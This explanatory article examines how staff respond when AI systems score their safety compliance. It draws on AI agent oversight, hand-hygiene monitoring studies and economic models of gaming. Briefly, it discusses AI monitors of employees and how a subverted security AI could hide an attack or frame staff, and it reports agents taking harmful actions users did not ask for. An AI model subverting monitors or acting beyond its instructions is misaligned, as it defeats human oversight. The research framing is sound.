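# How staff respond when AI monitors their safety compliance

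## What does it mean for an AI to monitor the people responsible for safety?

In AI monitoring of safety compliance, an AI system checks whether the people who supervise a dangerous process follow safety procedures. The process may be driving a truck, caring for patients on a ward or running a computer program that acts on its own. Organisations that do dangerous work, including companies that build AI, have begun to use such systems.

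Employers used machines to monitor staff well before AI. *EPM 20/20*, a research review, defines electronic performance monitoring as the use of technology to observe, record and analyse information that relates, directly or indirectly, to how people do their jobs. This covers both a device that logs a driver's hours and an AI system that reads a nurse's notes. Here, "electronic monitor" means one of the simpler devices, and "AI monitor" means an AI system that observes or scores whether people follow a procedure. Unlike an electronic monitor, an AI monitor can judge content, such as whether the reason a worker gave for a decision fits the case.

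### The process, the overseer and the monitor

Suppose an AI company uses an AI agent, a program that carries out multi-step tasks on its own, to write and run code. Most of the agent's commands are harmless and run immediately. When the agent proposes a command that isn't on the company's pre-approved list, it has to stop until an engineer reviews the command. A separate AI system then scores how well the engineer's review followed the company's procedure.

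The hazardous process here is the agent's work on the company's code and computers. The engineer is the overseer, a person whose job is to supervise such a process. Security guards and drivers who supervise partly automated cars are also overseers. The AI monitor is the AI system that scores the reviews.

The lower part of this arrangement comes close to what AI companies describe in public. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) modeled a generic AI company using developers' published material, filling some gaps with assumptions. In their model, a person usually has to approve commands outside a pre-approved list, and a person reviews the agent's code before it enters the company's codebase. A safety and security team directs the engineer, who directs the agent, which changes the code. The engineer therefore controls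 the agent but is also controlled by the team. The model includes automated monitoring of the agent's sessions, whereas the monitoring in the running example is of the human, one level higher.

There are reasons to monitor the people responsible for safety. Carlucci and colleagues argue that review can weaken even when everyone follows the rules, because the same reviewers have to divide their attention among a growing volume of agent-written code. They recommend giving auditors figures on the quality of a sample of reviews. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) distinguish the task an AI system performs from the human layers that oversee it. They likewise call for ways to evaluate whether oversight works, and add that compliance criteria are hard to turn into tests.

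Manheim and Homewood (2025) point out in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* that some automated systems include a human only "to check a box". The person approves what the machine has already decided, and the system isn't designed to use their judgement. If the engineer has this kind of role, an AI monitor can report only how faithfully the engineer gives that approval.

### What a monitor can observe

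Suppose the procedure for each command has four steps: read the command, look up which files and systems it would change, compare it with the task the agent was given, and write down a reason for the decision. How much of this could a monitor see?

Logs show what the engineer opened and approved, and when. They can prove that a step was skipped, since nobody can check a list of files without opening it, but an opened file is weak evidence that anyone read it. Similarly, three seconds is too short to review a long script, but an engineer who took three minutes may have spent them on something else. Messages and written reasons are closer evidence of the engineer's thinking, and an AI monitor's clearest advantage over a timer is that it can read them, although they only describe the check. Video is most useful when the safety step is a physical action, such as washing hands, and adds little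 when the step is a judgement made at a screen.

Gaube and colleagues define oversight as effective when it makes harm less likely and less severe. It is hard to judge a reviewer by these outcomes over a short period because harmful commands are rare. If one command in a thousand would do damage and the engineer reviews fifty a day, a damaging command turns up about once in twenty working days on average, and more than a third of such periods contain none. A careless reviewer can therefore go weeks with the same spotless record as a careful one.

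Most of what a monitor records is a proxy for careful work. Gaube and colleagues divide an overseer's monitoring into having the right information, noticing the cues in it that matter, and interpreting them correctly. A monitor can confirm that the information was on the engineer's screen, but not that the engineer noticed the cues or interpreted them correctly. The log of a review could look perfect even if a reviewer acting in good faith never judged the code independently. Carlucci and colleagues describe a reviewer who reads the agent's own explanation before or alongside its code and then confirms the explanation instead, a hazard they think affects careful reviewers too.

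Recorded compliance is the share of required safety steps that the monitor counts as done. Actual compliance is the share that people properly did. In an invented example, an engineer handles 250 reviews a week with four required steps each, or 1,000 steps in total. The engineer properly does 800 of them, and the monitor counts 960 as done, so recorded compliance is 96 per cent and actual compliance is 80 per cent. The difference of 160 steps hides errors in both directions, because the monitor may have credited 170 steps that the engineer skimped and missed ten that the engineer did properly. A violation report based on one of those ten is a false flag, meaning a report against someone who did the work.

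The monitor's own record can't establish actual compliance, so an employer needs another source. One is an independent audit, which checks a random sample of work by a method that neither the staff nor the monitor controls. Another is a seeded test, in which someone places a known fault or threat in normal work to see whether the overseer catches it. In the recorded conversation *Control & Computer Security*, Steve Kelly (2025), a retired FBI special agent, gives the example of American airport security, where the agency that screens passengers occasionally sends forbidden items through its own checkpoints. Kelly notes that this is easy because screeners look for a specific, finite set of things. The engineer's case is harder because a dangerous command can take many forms.

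### One log, several purposes

The record of the engineer's reviews can also serve purposes unrelated to safety. An employer could count the reviews per hour to measure productivity, search the record for unusual file access that may reveal a leak, or use it to train an AI system to do the reviewing. Staff may accept monitoring for one of these purposes and resent it for another, so evidence about one may not apply to the others.

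Research gives some support for treating the purposes of monitoring separately. Ravid (2020) proposes that the effects of monitoring depend on the combination of its purpose, its invasiveness, its timing and how open the employer is about it. Purpose here means the reason the employer gives, though the employer may also use the data in other ways. Ravid, White and colleagues pooled earlier results in *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers* and found no gain in performance when monitoring had no explicit purpose.

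Productivity monitoring can also undermine safety. Gaube and colleagues warn that productivity targets may reward overseers for quickly accepting an AI system's output when they should question it. If an employer uses the same log to score an engineer's speed and safety, the engineer has to decide which matters more.

Monitoring for leaks targets the insider threat, meaning harm by someone with legitimate access. *Workplace Surveillance and Insider Threat Risk Management* (2026) cites studies of real-time camera systems and of software that models users' behaviour and flags anomalies. These tools are meant to find a rare wrongdoer, whereas safety compliance concerns everyone's ordinary work, most of which is well meant.

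Someone other than the employer could also run the monitor. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers how outsiders could check that AI researchers comply with an agreed ban on certain work. One option is to install monitoring software on the work devices of high-risk organisations and researchers. Inspectors would be in charge of it, and the analysis would be automated to protect privacy. The software would look for forbidden research, but it wouldn't show whether anyone had carefully reviewed an agent's commands.

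### The case for using AI, and two replies

The main argument for AI monitors is the volume they can review. A manager who properly rechecked all 250 of the engineer's weekly reviews might need nearly as long as the engineer did, so human supervisors check only a sample. In the company that Carlucci and colleagues model, people examine only a minority of the agent's sessions in depth. An AI monitor can read every review, and do so more cheaply than any human supervisor could.

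In *Access to powerful AI might make computer security radically easier*, Buck Shlegeris (2024) of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, proposed that AI companies use AI to guard against employees stealing their models or misusing their computers. The AI system would look at what staff do on company systems, in context, and rate how suspicious each action is. It would block the most suspicious actions and alert a colleague, and mark milder cases for later review. Companies already require a second person to approve some sensitive actions. Shlegeris argued that cheap AI labour could extend that kind of scrutiny to everything, with fewer missed threats and fewer false alarms. The proposal assumed that the AI system was not itself working against the company, and Shlegeris was very unsure how much such measures would reduce security risk overall.

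One reader replied that staff would resist. Good access control requires people to change how they work, which is slow, and employees in a fast-moving industry can threaten to join a competitor if their company adds friction they see no point in. The reader allowed that things could go better if the secure way of working were also quicker. Shlegeris has since conceded much of this, and in the conversation with Kelly called engineers "spoiled" and their dislike of annoyance an underrated difficulty. In Kelly's experience in government, most minor violations come from people trying to get the job done. Such well-meant shortcuts make malice harder to pick out when the goal is to catch spies, but they are the central problem for safety compliance, because the monitor is there to find them.

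The other reply was that the monitor becomes a new point of failure. The more a company hands over to security AIs, the more an attacker gains by subverting them, and a corrupted monitor could hide an attack or direct suspicion at the employees who noticed it. This objection challenges an assumption that Shlegeris had stated openly, so it limits the proposal more than it refutes it. The same problem arises in safety monitoring. If managers stop checking reviews because the AI monitor checks them, a fault in the monitor leaves the engineer's work unchecked. Manheim and Homewood make the general point that whoever relies on a system of oversight has to oversee that system too.

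### How people may respond

Neither reply covers the most common case, in which the monitor works, nobody is malicious, and the engineer adapts to being scored. The table lists five responses.

| Response | Meaning | In the running example |
|---|---|---|
| Gaming | Acting to improve the record without improving the safety work it stands for | The engineer writes fuller reasons because they raise the score, and checks the commands no more closely than before |
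| Displacement | Obeying the monitored rule while taking more risk in something the monitor does not cover | The engineer reviews commands by the book and makes up the time by skimming the agent's finished code |
| Tampering | Altering the monitor, its inputs or its records | The engineer changes the log of a review afterwards |
| Underreporting | Failing to report errors, injuries or near misses that one should report | The engineer approves a destructive command, stops it just in time and tells nobody |
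| Observation effect | A change in behaviour caused by knowing that one is watched, often called the Hawthorne effect | The engineer reads commands more slowly in the weeks after the monitor arrives |

Gaming raises recorded compliance without changing actual compliance. The observation effect may raise both, as the employer hoped, though the gain may fade. Under displacement, the compliance record can be completely accurate about the steps it covers while the danger grows elsewhere.

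When staff underreport, the company loses information that the monitor never had. A near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not, often leaves no trace unless the person involved speaks up. Companies therefore keep separate routes for reports. According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026), Anthropic gives employees three main channels for safety concerns, including an anonymous one for possible breaches of its safety commitments. An engineer who is worried about their compliance score may still not use such a channel.

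### What the evidence can support

No published study appears to have observed AI company staff while an AI monitor scored their safety compliance, so how often any of this happens at AI companies is unknown. The work on AI companies described so far consists of models, frameworks and proposals, and Carlucci and colleagues say they have not confirmed that the hazards they describe occur in practice.

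The closest evidence comes from studies of monitoring in hospitals, trucking, security and aviation, often by electronic monitors much simpler than an AI system. The results of these studies conflict, as *EPM 20/20* reports of electronic monitoring in general. An AI monitor that reads content might be harder to game than a device that counts one thing, but it might also be harder for staff to predict, and so harder to trust. For these reasons, findings from other workplaces are a better guide to why people respond as they do than to how many will respond that way. For example, the share of truck drivers who falsified a log can't be used to estimate how many engineers would do something similar, because their work and the stakes are different, but the drivers' reasons may well apply to engineers too.

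## How well do people carry out safety checks, and does monitoring improve them?

People who have to repeat the same safety check many times a day often stop doing it properly, which is a reason to monitor them. Anthropic has measured this problem among users who approve an AI agent's commands. Hospitals have studied a similar problem with hand cleaning for much longer, and most of the evidence on whether monitoring helps comes from them.

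### Approving an AI agent's commands

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, can stop before it runs a command and ask the user for permission, like the agent in the running example. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports what amounts to a seeded test of these prompts. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only the displayed text changed, so nothing dangerous could run. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered.

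Testers blocked the dangerous command 143 times out of 1,053, or 13.6 per cent. Auto mode, an AI classifier that reviews commands in the user's place, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent. The classifier caught 800 that people approved, while people caught six that it let through. The testers blocked about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue or habit is the obvious explanation, but testers who click through quickly also see more prompts, so they may make up more of the later results and account for some of the fall.

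In real use, people approve 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission prompts. Careful reviewers could also have a high approval rate. If one command in a thousand is harmful, a perfect reviewer who blocked only harmful commands would approve 99.9 per cent. The same users reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent presents, which is more informative because it shows that they do push back on some kinds of question. About 62 per cent of them have at some point turned the permission prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts off.

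Interviews suggest that developers who use AI coding agents are selective about what they check. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 experienced users of these agents, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also work. Most rarely watched an agent while it ran, and those who looked at its logs skimmed them. They put more effort into reviewing the finished code, and reviewed it more closely when more was at stake. One developer read and approved every line because other teams would make decisions that relied on knowing exactly how the code worked. Another was happy to let the agent "run wild" on a prototype.

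The main reason for caution about Anthropic's experiment is that the testers worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects, and bad approvals had no consequences for them. Engineers guarding their own company's systems might well catch more than the testers' 13.6 per cent. Anthropic's data from real sessions show a similar pattern. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. But users had chosen their own mode, an AI model graded the harm, and Anthropic was testing a product that it was about to make the default.

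The case for an AI monitor would be strong even if working engineers caught several times as many dangerous commands as the testers did. In the experiment, 910 people approved a dangerous command. An electronic monitor that only counted answered prompts would have recorded them all as compliant, while an AI monitor using Anthropic's classifier would have raised an alarm on 800 of them.

A company could respond by letting the classifier do the reviewing, as auto mode does. However, the classifier missed 11 per cent of the dangerous commands, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems. Anthropic compared people with a classifier but did not test whether people would do these reviews more carefully if they knew an AI monitor was scoring them.

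### Hand cleaning with and without an observer

Hospitals provide better evidence on this question, because both people and devices have measured how often staff there clean their hands. World Health Organization (WHO) guidelines name five moments when health workers should do this, such as before touching a patient and after contact with body fluids. Compliance is the share of these occasions on which they clean their hands. It averaged 38.7 per cent at baseline in a WHO analysis cited by Lin, Lv and colleagues (2026) in *Artificial intelligence for monitoring hand hygiene compliance in healthcare settings*. Compliance also falls over a long shift. In a study of more than 4,000 caregivers, described in UCLA Anderson Review's *Hospital Hand-Washing*, caregivers cleaned their hands on entering a room 43 per cent of the time at the start of a 12-hour shift and 35 per cent at the end.

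Hospitals usually measure compliance by sending someone to watch, but staff comply more when they know they are being watched. *Identifying heterogeneity in the Hawthorne effect on hand hygiene observation* (Wu, Lee and colleagues, 2018) compared the records of 38 open observers at a teaching hospital in Taiwan with those of 93 students who watched secretly during their training. The study matched 3,047 pairs of observations by occupation, department, location and time. Hand hygiene compliance was 78 per cent with open observers and 55 per cent with secret ones.

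Nurses' compliance was 84 per cent under open observation and 54 per cent under secret observation, a difference of 30 percentage points. Physicians' compliance differed by 11 points, at 68 and 57 per cent. Nurses therefore complied more than physicians when observed openly, but slightly less when observed secretly. A manager who saw only the open audits would have blamed physicians for a problem that nurses also had.

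Casaroto, Generoso and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing human to electronic observers to monitor hand hygiene compliance*, compared sensors with human observers in two rooms of an intensive care unit in São Paulo. In the first phase, the two methods roughly agreed when they covered the same periods, with observers recording 56.3 per cent compliance and the device 51.0 per cent. In the second phase, an infrared camera also ran when no observer was there. While an observer was present, the observer recorded 64.7 per cent compliance and the device 70.6 per cent. The device recorded 40.3 per cent when no observer was present, over more than 26,000 occasions.

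The drop of 24 to 30 points is similar to the gap in Taiwan, but the equipment was unreliable. The system had technical problems almost half the time during validation, and the infrared camera did not run continuously until two months into the second phase. The observers were physicians who hid what they were doing and, if asked, said they were looking for problems to correct in the unit. If the observation effect explains the gap, staff did not need to know about a hand hygiene audit to behave differently, and the presence of a colleague with no patients to see may have been enough.

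The third comparison comes from a German intensive care unit with dispensers that reported every use by Wi-Fi. In *Validity of hand antisepsis adherence observations* (Rahe, Exner and Kruse, 2026), a trained student openly watched staff on ten mornings and recorded 70 per cent compliance. The researchers used dispenser counts from mornings without an observer to estimate that the usual rate was about 53 per cent. This is a rough figure from one unit, but dispenser use clearly rose when the student started watching and returned to its previous level as soon as the student stopped.

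The observer's standing seems to matter too. A well-known hygiene specialist had recorded compliance of 80 to 85 per cent in the same unit over the years. Rahe and colleagues concluded that more training was unlikely to help, because the staff knew what to do and did it when someone was writing it down. The dispensers recorded every use at all hours without linking any of them to a person, and this evidently did not affect staff the way a student taking notes did.

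### Monitors that stay on

An observer's effect may end when the observer leaves, but staff can wear a monitoring device all shift. In *Effect of Wearing a Novel Electronic Wearable Device on Hand Hygiene Compliance*, Pires, Gayet-Ageron and colleagues (2021) hoped that this would make health workers feel permanently observed. They gave 97 volunteers at a geriatric hospital in Geneva a wristband and a bottle of hand rub with a flow meter. In this stepped-wedge trial, every ward eventually got the device, but in random order, so the researchers could compare wards that had it with wards still waiting. For the first month on each ward, the device recorded silently. After that, it vibrated when the worker had poured enough hand rub and again after 15 seconds of rubbing. Human auditors measured compliance separately.

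The trial did not show that the device made people clean their hands more often. After adjustment for time and other factors, the odds that a worker cleaned their hands when required were 1.03 times what they were before the device arrived. The 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 0.75 to 1.42, so the trial could have missed a moderate increase or decrease.

Technique did improve. The share of hand rubs with enough liquid rose from 10.2 to 30.5 per cent, and the share that lasted long enough rose from 11.4 to 26.9 per cent. The device was already recording during the silent month used as the baseline, which suggests that the vibration, not the recording, caused the improvement. The vibration only guided people who had already started cleaning their hands, so it could not remind anyone to start.

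The compliance that auditors observed fell from 73.5 per cent in the first month of the trial to 56.6 per cent in the last. Pires and colleagues suspect that being watched affected staff less over time, because the same auditors kept returning to them. If so, the later figure is closer to normal behaviour. The researchers could not check this against the device's counts, because too much of the data was missing due to faults.

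A monitor that only counts whether people clean their hands would miss how well they do it. *Updates and future directions regarding hand hygiene in the healthcare setting* (Tartari, Bellissimo-Rodrigues and colleagues, 2024) cites a hospital in Basel where staff cleaned their hands on 93.2 per cent of occasions, but adherence to the WHO's six-step technique was only 8.5 per cent. A monitor that counted dispenser uses would record excellent compliance there, even though compliance would be very low if the full technique were required. The low figure probably overstates the danger, because a simpler three-step technique removes microbes about as well.

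The strongest evidence for monitoring comes from a much larger study of devices that identified individuals. *Motivating Process Compliance Through Individual Electronic Monitoring* (Staats, Dai and colleagues, 2015) analysed three and a half years of data from 71 units in 42 hospitals, covering more than 20 million occasions for hand cleaning. More than 5,200 caregivers wore radio badges that showed who had used a dispenser. Units switched the system on at different times, so the researchers could separate its effect from general trends. The data came from a company that used the system to monitor hospital staff.

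Compliance rose sharply when tracking began. According to UCLA Anderson Review, dispenser use went from 28.4 to 46 times a day per bed, while use by staff without badges did not change. Use by staff with badges kept rising until the twentieth month and then declined. By the third year it was back to its level in the first month of monitoring, still far above its level before tracking. The researchers calculated that the whole gain would take about ten years to disappear at that rate.

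These results are far better than those from Geneva, and differences between the studies could explain why. Human auditors were already watching the Geneva volunteers before the device was introduced, so the volunteers may have had less room to improve. The badges also made individuals answerable to their managers, whereas the wristband was mainly a prompt. Staats and colleagues found larger gains in units that already had stronger norms of hand cleaning, so the units that most needed to improve gained the least from monitoring.

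Nine units later stopped tracking individuals, but their dispensers continued to count uses. Dispenser use in these units fell to 28.4 times a day per bed, about a fifth below the 35 recorded before tracking began. The researchers suggest that tracking had displaced people's own reasons for cleaning their hands, and that those reasons did not return when it ended. Units where the programme was already going badly may also have been more likely to drop it. With only nine units and no random assignment, the data are not enough to show which explanation is right.

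The loss of the gain is easier to believe, because the same thing has happened elsewhere. Tartari and colleagues describe a crossover study that alternated six-week periods with and without automated feedback. Compliance rose by as much as 104.5 per cent with the feedback, roughly doubling, and returned to its starting level or below when the feedback stopped.

There is much less evidence on AI monitors than on badges and counters. Lin and colleagues reviewed 45 studies of AI for hand hygiene and found mostly small technical tests. The most encouraging result came from a burn centre that combined badges, motion sensors and cameras with weekly feedback to each worker. Compliance rose from 58.5 to 80.5 per cent, but this is a before-and-after comparison of 41 workers at one site.

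Accuracy is also a problem. One camera system recognised hand-washing steps with 95 per cent accuracy for nurses it had been trained on, but with as little as 56 per cent accuracy for other nurses, a level at which it would routinely flag staff wrongly.

### Infections and accidents

Better compliance is useful only if it reduces harm, such as infections or accidents. No randomised trial of AI cameras appears to have measured both compliance and these outcomes. Lin and colleagues call for trials that could show a lasting clinical benefit, and Rahe and colleagues see no convincing data yet that the newer technologies reduce infections.

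The available figures are encouraging but hard to interpret. At the hospital that Wu and colleagues studied, the rate of hospital-acquired infections had earlier fallen from 3.7 to 3.1 per cent during a hand hygiene campaign. Open observation and feedback were only part of that campaign, so they may explain only part of the fall. RFID Journal's *RFID Helps Hospitals Clean Up Their Act* relays one hospital's own report of a 217 per cent improvement in compliance and 20 per cent fewer infections over 44 months. Even if these figures are accurate, infections changed far less than compliance did, as one would expect when dirty hands are only one of several causes.

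Outside hospitals, the most striking results come from sources with a commercial interest. Samsara, which sells AI dashboard cameras, reported 73 per cent fewer crashes over 30 months in truck fleets that also used alerts and coaching, according to *Report validates safety benefits of AI-enabled dash cams*. The construction trade show CONEXPO-CON/AGG describes a pilot of camera-based coaching in which compliance reached nearly 100 per cent and the frequency of injury compensation claims fell by more than half. Neither account mentions a control group. The drop in claims is also hard to interpret, because it could reflect fewer injuries or fewer injured workers filing claims.

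An employer can expect people to perform a simple, countable step more often when a monitor identifies them individually. The gain will probably last as long as the monitoring does, but weaken after a year or two. Quick feedback can also improve how well people perform the step. Both effects will probably end when the monitoring does, and it is still uncertain whether either prevents harm.

When an engineer reviews an agent's commands, the steps a monitor can count are opening the files and writing down a reason. The hospital studies give reason to expect that monitored engineers would do both more often. They give much less reason to expect better judgement about whether a command is dangerous, which is where Anthropic's testers failed. Researchers could test this by adapting Anthropic's experiment. They would tell half of the testers that an AI monitor will score their reviews, then compare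 how many dangerous commands each half blocks.

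## Why would a conscientious employee game a monitor?

An engineer can open every file, write down a reason for every decision and still judge the commands badly. Economists have a general explanation for why scoring the visible steps can worsen that judgment, even when the engineer is diligent and honest.

### Rewarding part of a job

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied jobs in which the employer can measure only some tasks. One example is paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to drill the narrow skills that the tests cover and neglect curiosity and creative thinking. Both could be right, because a bonus affects what people attend to as well as how hard they work.

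In the model, a worker divides effort between a measured task and an unmeasured one, and earns a fixed wage plus a bonus for measured performance. Holmstrom and Milgrom do not assume that people dislike all work. A worker on a fixed wage puts in some effort willingly and is happy to split it as the employer prefers. The best bonus rate, α, is:

α = (B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

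B₁ and B₂ are the values to the employer of a little more effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks, respectively. The C terms describe how quickly extra effort becomes a burden to the worker. The ratio C₁₂/C₂₂ is the amount of unmeasured effort the worker gives up for each extra unit of measured effort. The denominator shrinks the bonus if the worker dislikes risk (r) or the measure is noisy (σ²), but it is always positive, so a bonus is worthwhile only if the numerator is positive.

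Suppose the AI company can score how thoroughly the engineer documents each review, but not the judgement behind it. An extra hour of documentation is worth 1 to the company and an extra hour of judgement is worth 3. Each extra hour of documentation takes half an hour away from judgement. The numerator of the formula is then 1 − 3 × 0.5 = −0.5. Documentation is useful, but the company would lose by rewarding it. Since the company cannot reward judgement directly, it can only encourage it by reducing the reward for documentation.

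The result changes if one task makes the other easier. Opening the list of files that a command would change probably helps the engineer judge the command, so scoring that step is less risky. Requiring written reasons could help or hurt, because writing them takes time but may also make the engineer think about the decision. Whether a monitor does harm therefore depends partly on which steps it scores.

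Holmstrom and Milgrom also work through an extreme case, a builder renovating a house. The owner can measure whether the builder finishes on time, but not courtesy or attention to detail, without which the job is worthless. The builder doesn't mind how effort is divided among these. Even a small bonus for punctuality would then draw all of the builder's effort to finishing on time, so the best contract is a fixed fee. Most engineers do mind whether a command deletes a database, and they would not stop judging commands altogether for a better score, so the example shows the direction of the effect but not its size.

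The same rewards can also lead to outright cheating. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who gave students the answers to a state test to improve her own performance rating. Passing on the answers changes only the scores, unlike teaching to the test, which shifts effort towards something that still has some value.

### Measures that become targets

The economist Charles Goodhart noticed a related problem in monetary policy. In *Goodhart's Law* (2018), he recalls that statistical relationships policymakers had relied on broke down in the 1970s, and that the breakdown seemed worst for the ones they had chosen as targets. At a 1975 conference in Sydney, he joked that any such regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes", a remark that appears in print in *Problems of Monetary Management* (1984). The popular version,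 that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, is a later paraphrase.

Before the company scores written reasons, the engineers who write detailed ones may well be the careful ones. Once detail earns a higher score, careless engineers write detailed reasons too, without having to lie, and the company can no longer tell from the detail who is careful.

The psychologist Donald Campbell made a broader claim than Goodhart's, which is about the number itself, in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976). He argued that the more people use a number to make social decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the activity it was supposed to monitor. An engineer who spends longer polishing reasons has less time to read commands, so the reviews can get worse while the record of them improves.

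An AI monitor that reads content should reduce this problem. Holmstrom and Milgrom note that manufacturers who pay by the piece often monitor quality carefully as well. But staff may respond to the AI monitor in new ways. In *When Does Artificial Intelligence Trigger Employees to “Game the System”?* (2025), a viewpoint article from the operations research society INFORMS, Samuele Murtinu argues that when staff cannot see how an algorithm works, they concentrate on influencing the data it collects about them. Murtinu cites Uber drivers who coordinated when they logged in and out to trigger higher fares. The article is an argument, not a study, and the drivers wanted money rather than a better safety score, but it suggests that keeping the scoring rules secret would not be enough to prevent gaming.

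### A quota that does not fit the hour

Shortage of time can produce gaming without any bonus. Suppose a reviewer has 60 minutes and must sign off 20 items. A proper check takes 6 minutes. A cosmetic one, which leaves a normal-looking record and nothing else, takes 1. If the reviewer properly checks x items and signs off the rest cosmetically, then:

6x + (20 − x) = 60

This gives x = 8, so at most eight items get a proper check while the record shows 20. Recorded compliance is 100 per cent, but actual compliance is 40 per cent. If a manager raises the quota to 30, the equation becomes 6x + (30 − x) = 60 and proper checks fall to six. The record now shows 30 checks instead of 20, which looks like a 50 per cent improvement, but actual compliance has halved to 20 per cent.

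A reviewer who ignored the quota could properly check ten items in the hour. Cosmetic checks reduce that number to eight when the quota is 20 and six when it is 30. A conscientious reviewer might still do them, because the honest alternative is to leave half the items unsigned and take the blame for the delay.

Stricter monitoring can reduce the number of proper checks. Suppose the company sets its AI monitor to reject any review shorter than two minutes, so a cosmetic check takes two minutes instead of one. The equation becomes 6x + 2(20 − x) = 60, and proper checks fall from eight to five. The reviewer spends half the hour waiting for the two-minute minimum to pass on the other 15 items. With a quota of ten, the same reviewer would have time to check every item properly and so would not need to fake any checks.

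These sums assign every item the same risk, but experienced reviewers would not. The developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed looked more closely at code when more was at stake. A reviewer who picks the eight riskiest items might catch most of the dangerous ones, and this could be a sensible use of an hour that is too short to review all 20 properly. But the record contains 20 identical sign-offs, so a manager cannot tell that the reviewer had to choose, or whether they chose well.

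### Penalties and false flags

Even a reviewer with enough time may be tempted to save effort. A penalty can remove the temptation, but only if the monitor can tell faked work from honest work well enough.

Let c be the value of the effort that a person saves by faking a check, and F the penalty when the monitor flags one. Let p be the chance that the monitor flags a fake, and q the chance that it falsely flags honest work. A person who fakes saves c and can expect to lose pF on average. A person who does the work saves nothing and can still expect to lose qF. Honesty pays only if:

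c < (p − q)F

Suppose c = 15, F = 100 and the monitor catches 30% of fakes (p = 0.3). If it falsely flags honest employees 10% of the time (q = 0.1), the right-hand side is 20, which is more than c, so an employee does better by being honest. If it falsely flags them 20% of the time (q = 0.2), the right-hand side is 10, and the employee does better by faking. The monitor catches the same share of fakes in both cases, but more false flags mean that honest employees are in trouble more often anyway, so they have less to lose by faking.

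The employer could raise the penalty, but with q at 0.2, F would have to exceed 150. An honest reviewer would then expect to lose more than 30 on every check, over twice the value of the effort saved by faking. If the monitor flags honest work as often as fakes, no penalty is large enough to deter faking.

Making the monitor more sensitive may not help either, since a lower threshold usually flags more fakes and more honest work. If p rises to 0.5 and q to 0.4, the right-hand side is still 10, but the monitor flags twice as many honest people. This many false flags is plausible for some systems, such as the hand-washing camera that did poorly with nurses it had not been trained on.

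So far, the calculation covers a person who cares only about effort and penalties. Most conscientious people also care about doing the check properly. If m is the value a reviewer places on that, the condition becomes:

c < m + (p − q)F

With c still at 15, a reviewer whose m is 20 does the work even without a monitor. A reviewer whose m is 8 does it even when q is 0.2, because 8 + 10 = 18, which is more than 15. If a few unfair accusations reduce the second reviewer's m to 2, the total falls to 12, and a person who used to check carefully now gains by faking. Standard deterrence theory treats m as fixed, but other economists argue that control itself reduces m.

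### Control and willing effort

Frey (1993), in *Does Monitoring Increase Work Effort?*, accepted that monitoring disciplines people but argued that it can also make them work less hard. Employees often have an unwritten understanding with their employer, known as a psychological contract. If they take closer monitoring as a sign of distrust, they put in less effort. Frey called this effect crowding out. He expected it to outweigh discipline where working relationships are personal, but not where they are impersonal, as in a competitive market. On this view, close monitoring would do more damage in a small safety team that knows its managers well than among contractors paid by the hour to review commands.

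Falk and Kosfeld (2006), in *The Hidden Costs of Control*, tested the idea with a laboratory game. One player, the worker, starts with 120 points, and the other, the manager, starts with none. The worker decides how many points to give up, and the manager receives twice that number. A purely selfish worker would give nothing. Before the worker decides, the manager can either leave the choice open or impose a minimum of 5, 10 or 20 points, depending on the version of the game. Workers stated how much they would give with and without the minimum.

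| Minimum available to the manager | Average given when the manager left the choice open | Average given when the manager imposed the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | about 25 | about 12 |
| 10 points | about 23 | about 18 |
| 20 points | about 27 | about 25 |

Most workers gave less when the manager set a minimum, so the average fell in every version of the experiment, even though the minimum forced selfish workers to give more. Most of those who reacted badly said they saw the minimum as a sign of distrust. The lowest minimum reduced the average most, because it offended generous workers and gained little from selfish ones. The highest minimum gained enough from selfish workers to make up for nearly all of the loss.

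Unlike staff under AI monitoring, workers in the game could not evade the minimum the manager set. They could withdraw goodwill but could not fake anything, so the experiment is evidence about willing effort, not gaming. Willing effort still matters for the engineer, because the company can enforce a written reason for each decision but cannot make the engineer pay close attention to the command.

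Attempts to repeat the result have had mixed success. Schmelz and Ziegelmeyer (2020) note that laboratories in different countries have found different shares of people who are averse to control. Results also differ on whether these people's reactions outweigh the benefits of control. Schmelz and Ziegelmeyer suspect that the institutions people live under affect how they react, but say systematic evidence has been missing.

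The details of the control seem to matter too. In a later version of the game, the damage disappeared when the minimum applied to both players. In another laboratory experiment, where people did a real task, most worked harder under monitoring, and signs of lost motivation appeared only when the monitoring passed a certain intensity.

Field evidence is less favourable to the idea. *Is There a Hidden Cost of Control in Naturally Occurring Markets?* reports an experiment in a real labour market, with data from nearly 3,000 households, and finds little sign that control backfired. The workers did return favours, as Frey's account predicts, but they worked hardest when their reward was conditional. Conditional rewards are not the same as close monitoring, so this result is stronger evidence against a general hidden cost of control than against Frey's claim about personal relationships.

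### What should happen when an employer tightens monitoring?

The three explanations lead to different predictions.

| Explanation | When the employer tightens monitoring | When monitoring ends |
|---|---|---|
| Several tasks | Scored work increases, and unscored work that competes with it gets worse | Attention returns to the unscored work |
| Deterrence | People fake less, provided that the monitor catches more fakes without also flagging much more honest work | Faking returns to its earlier level |
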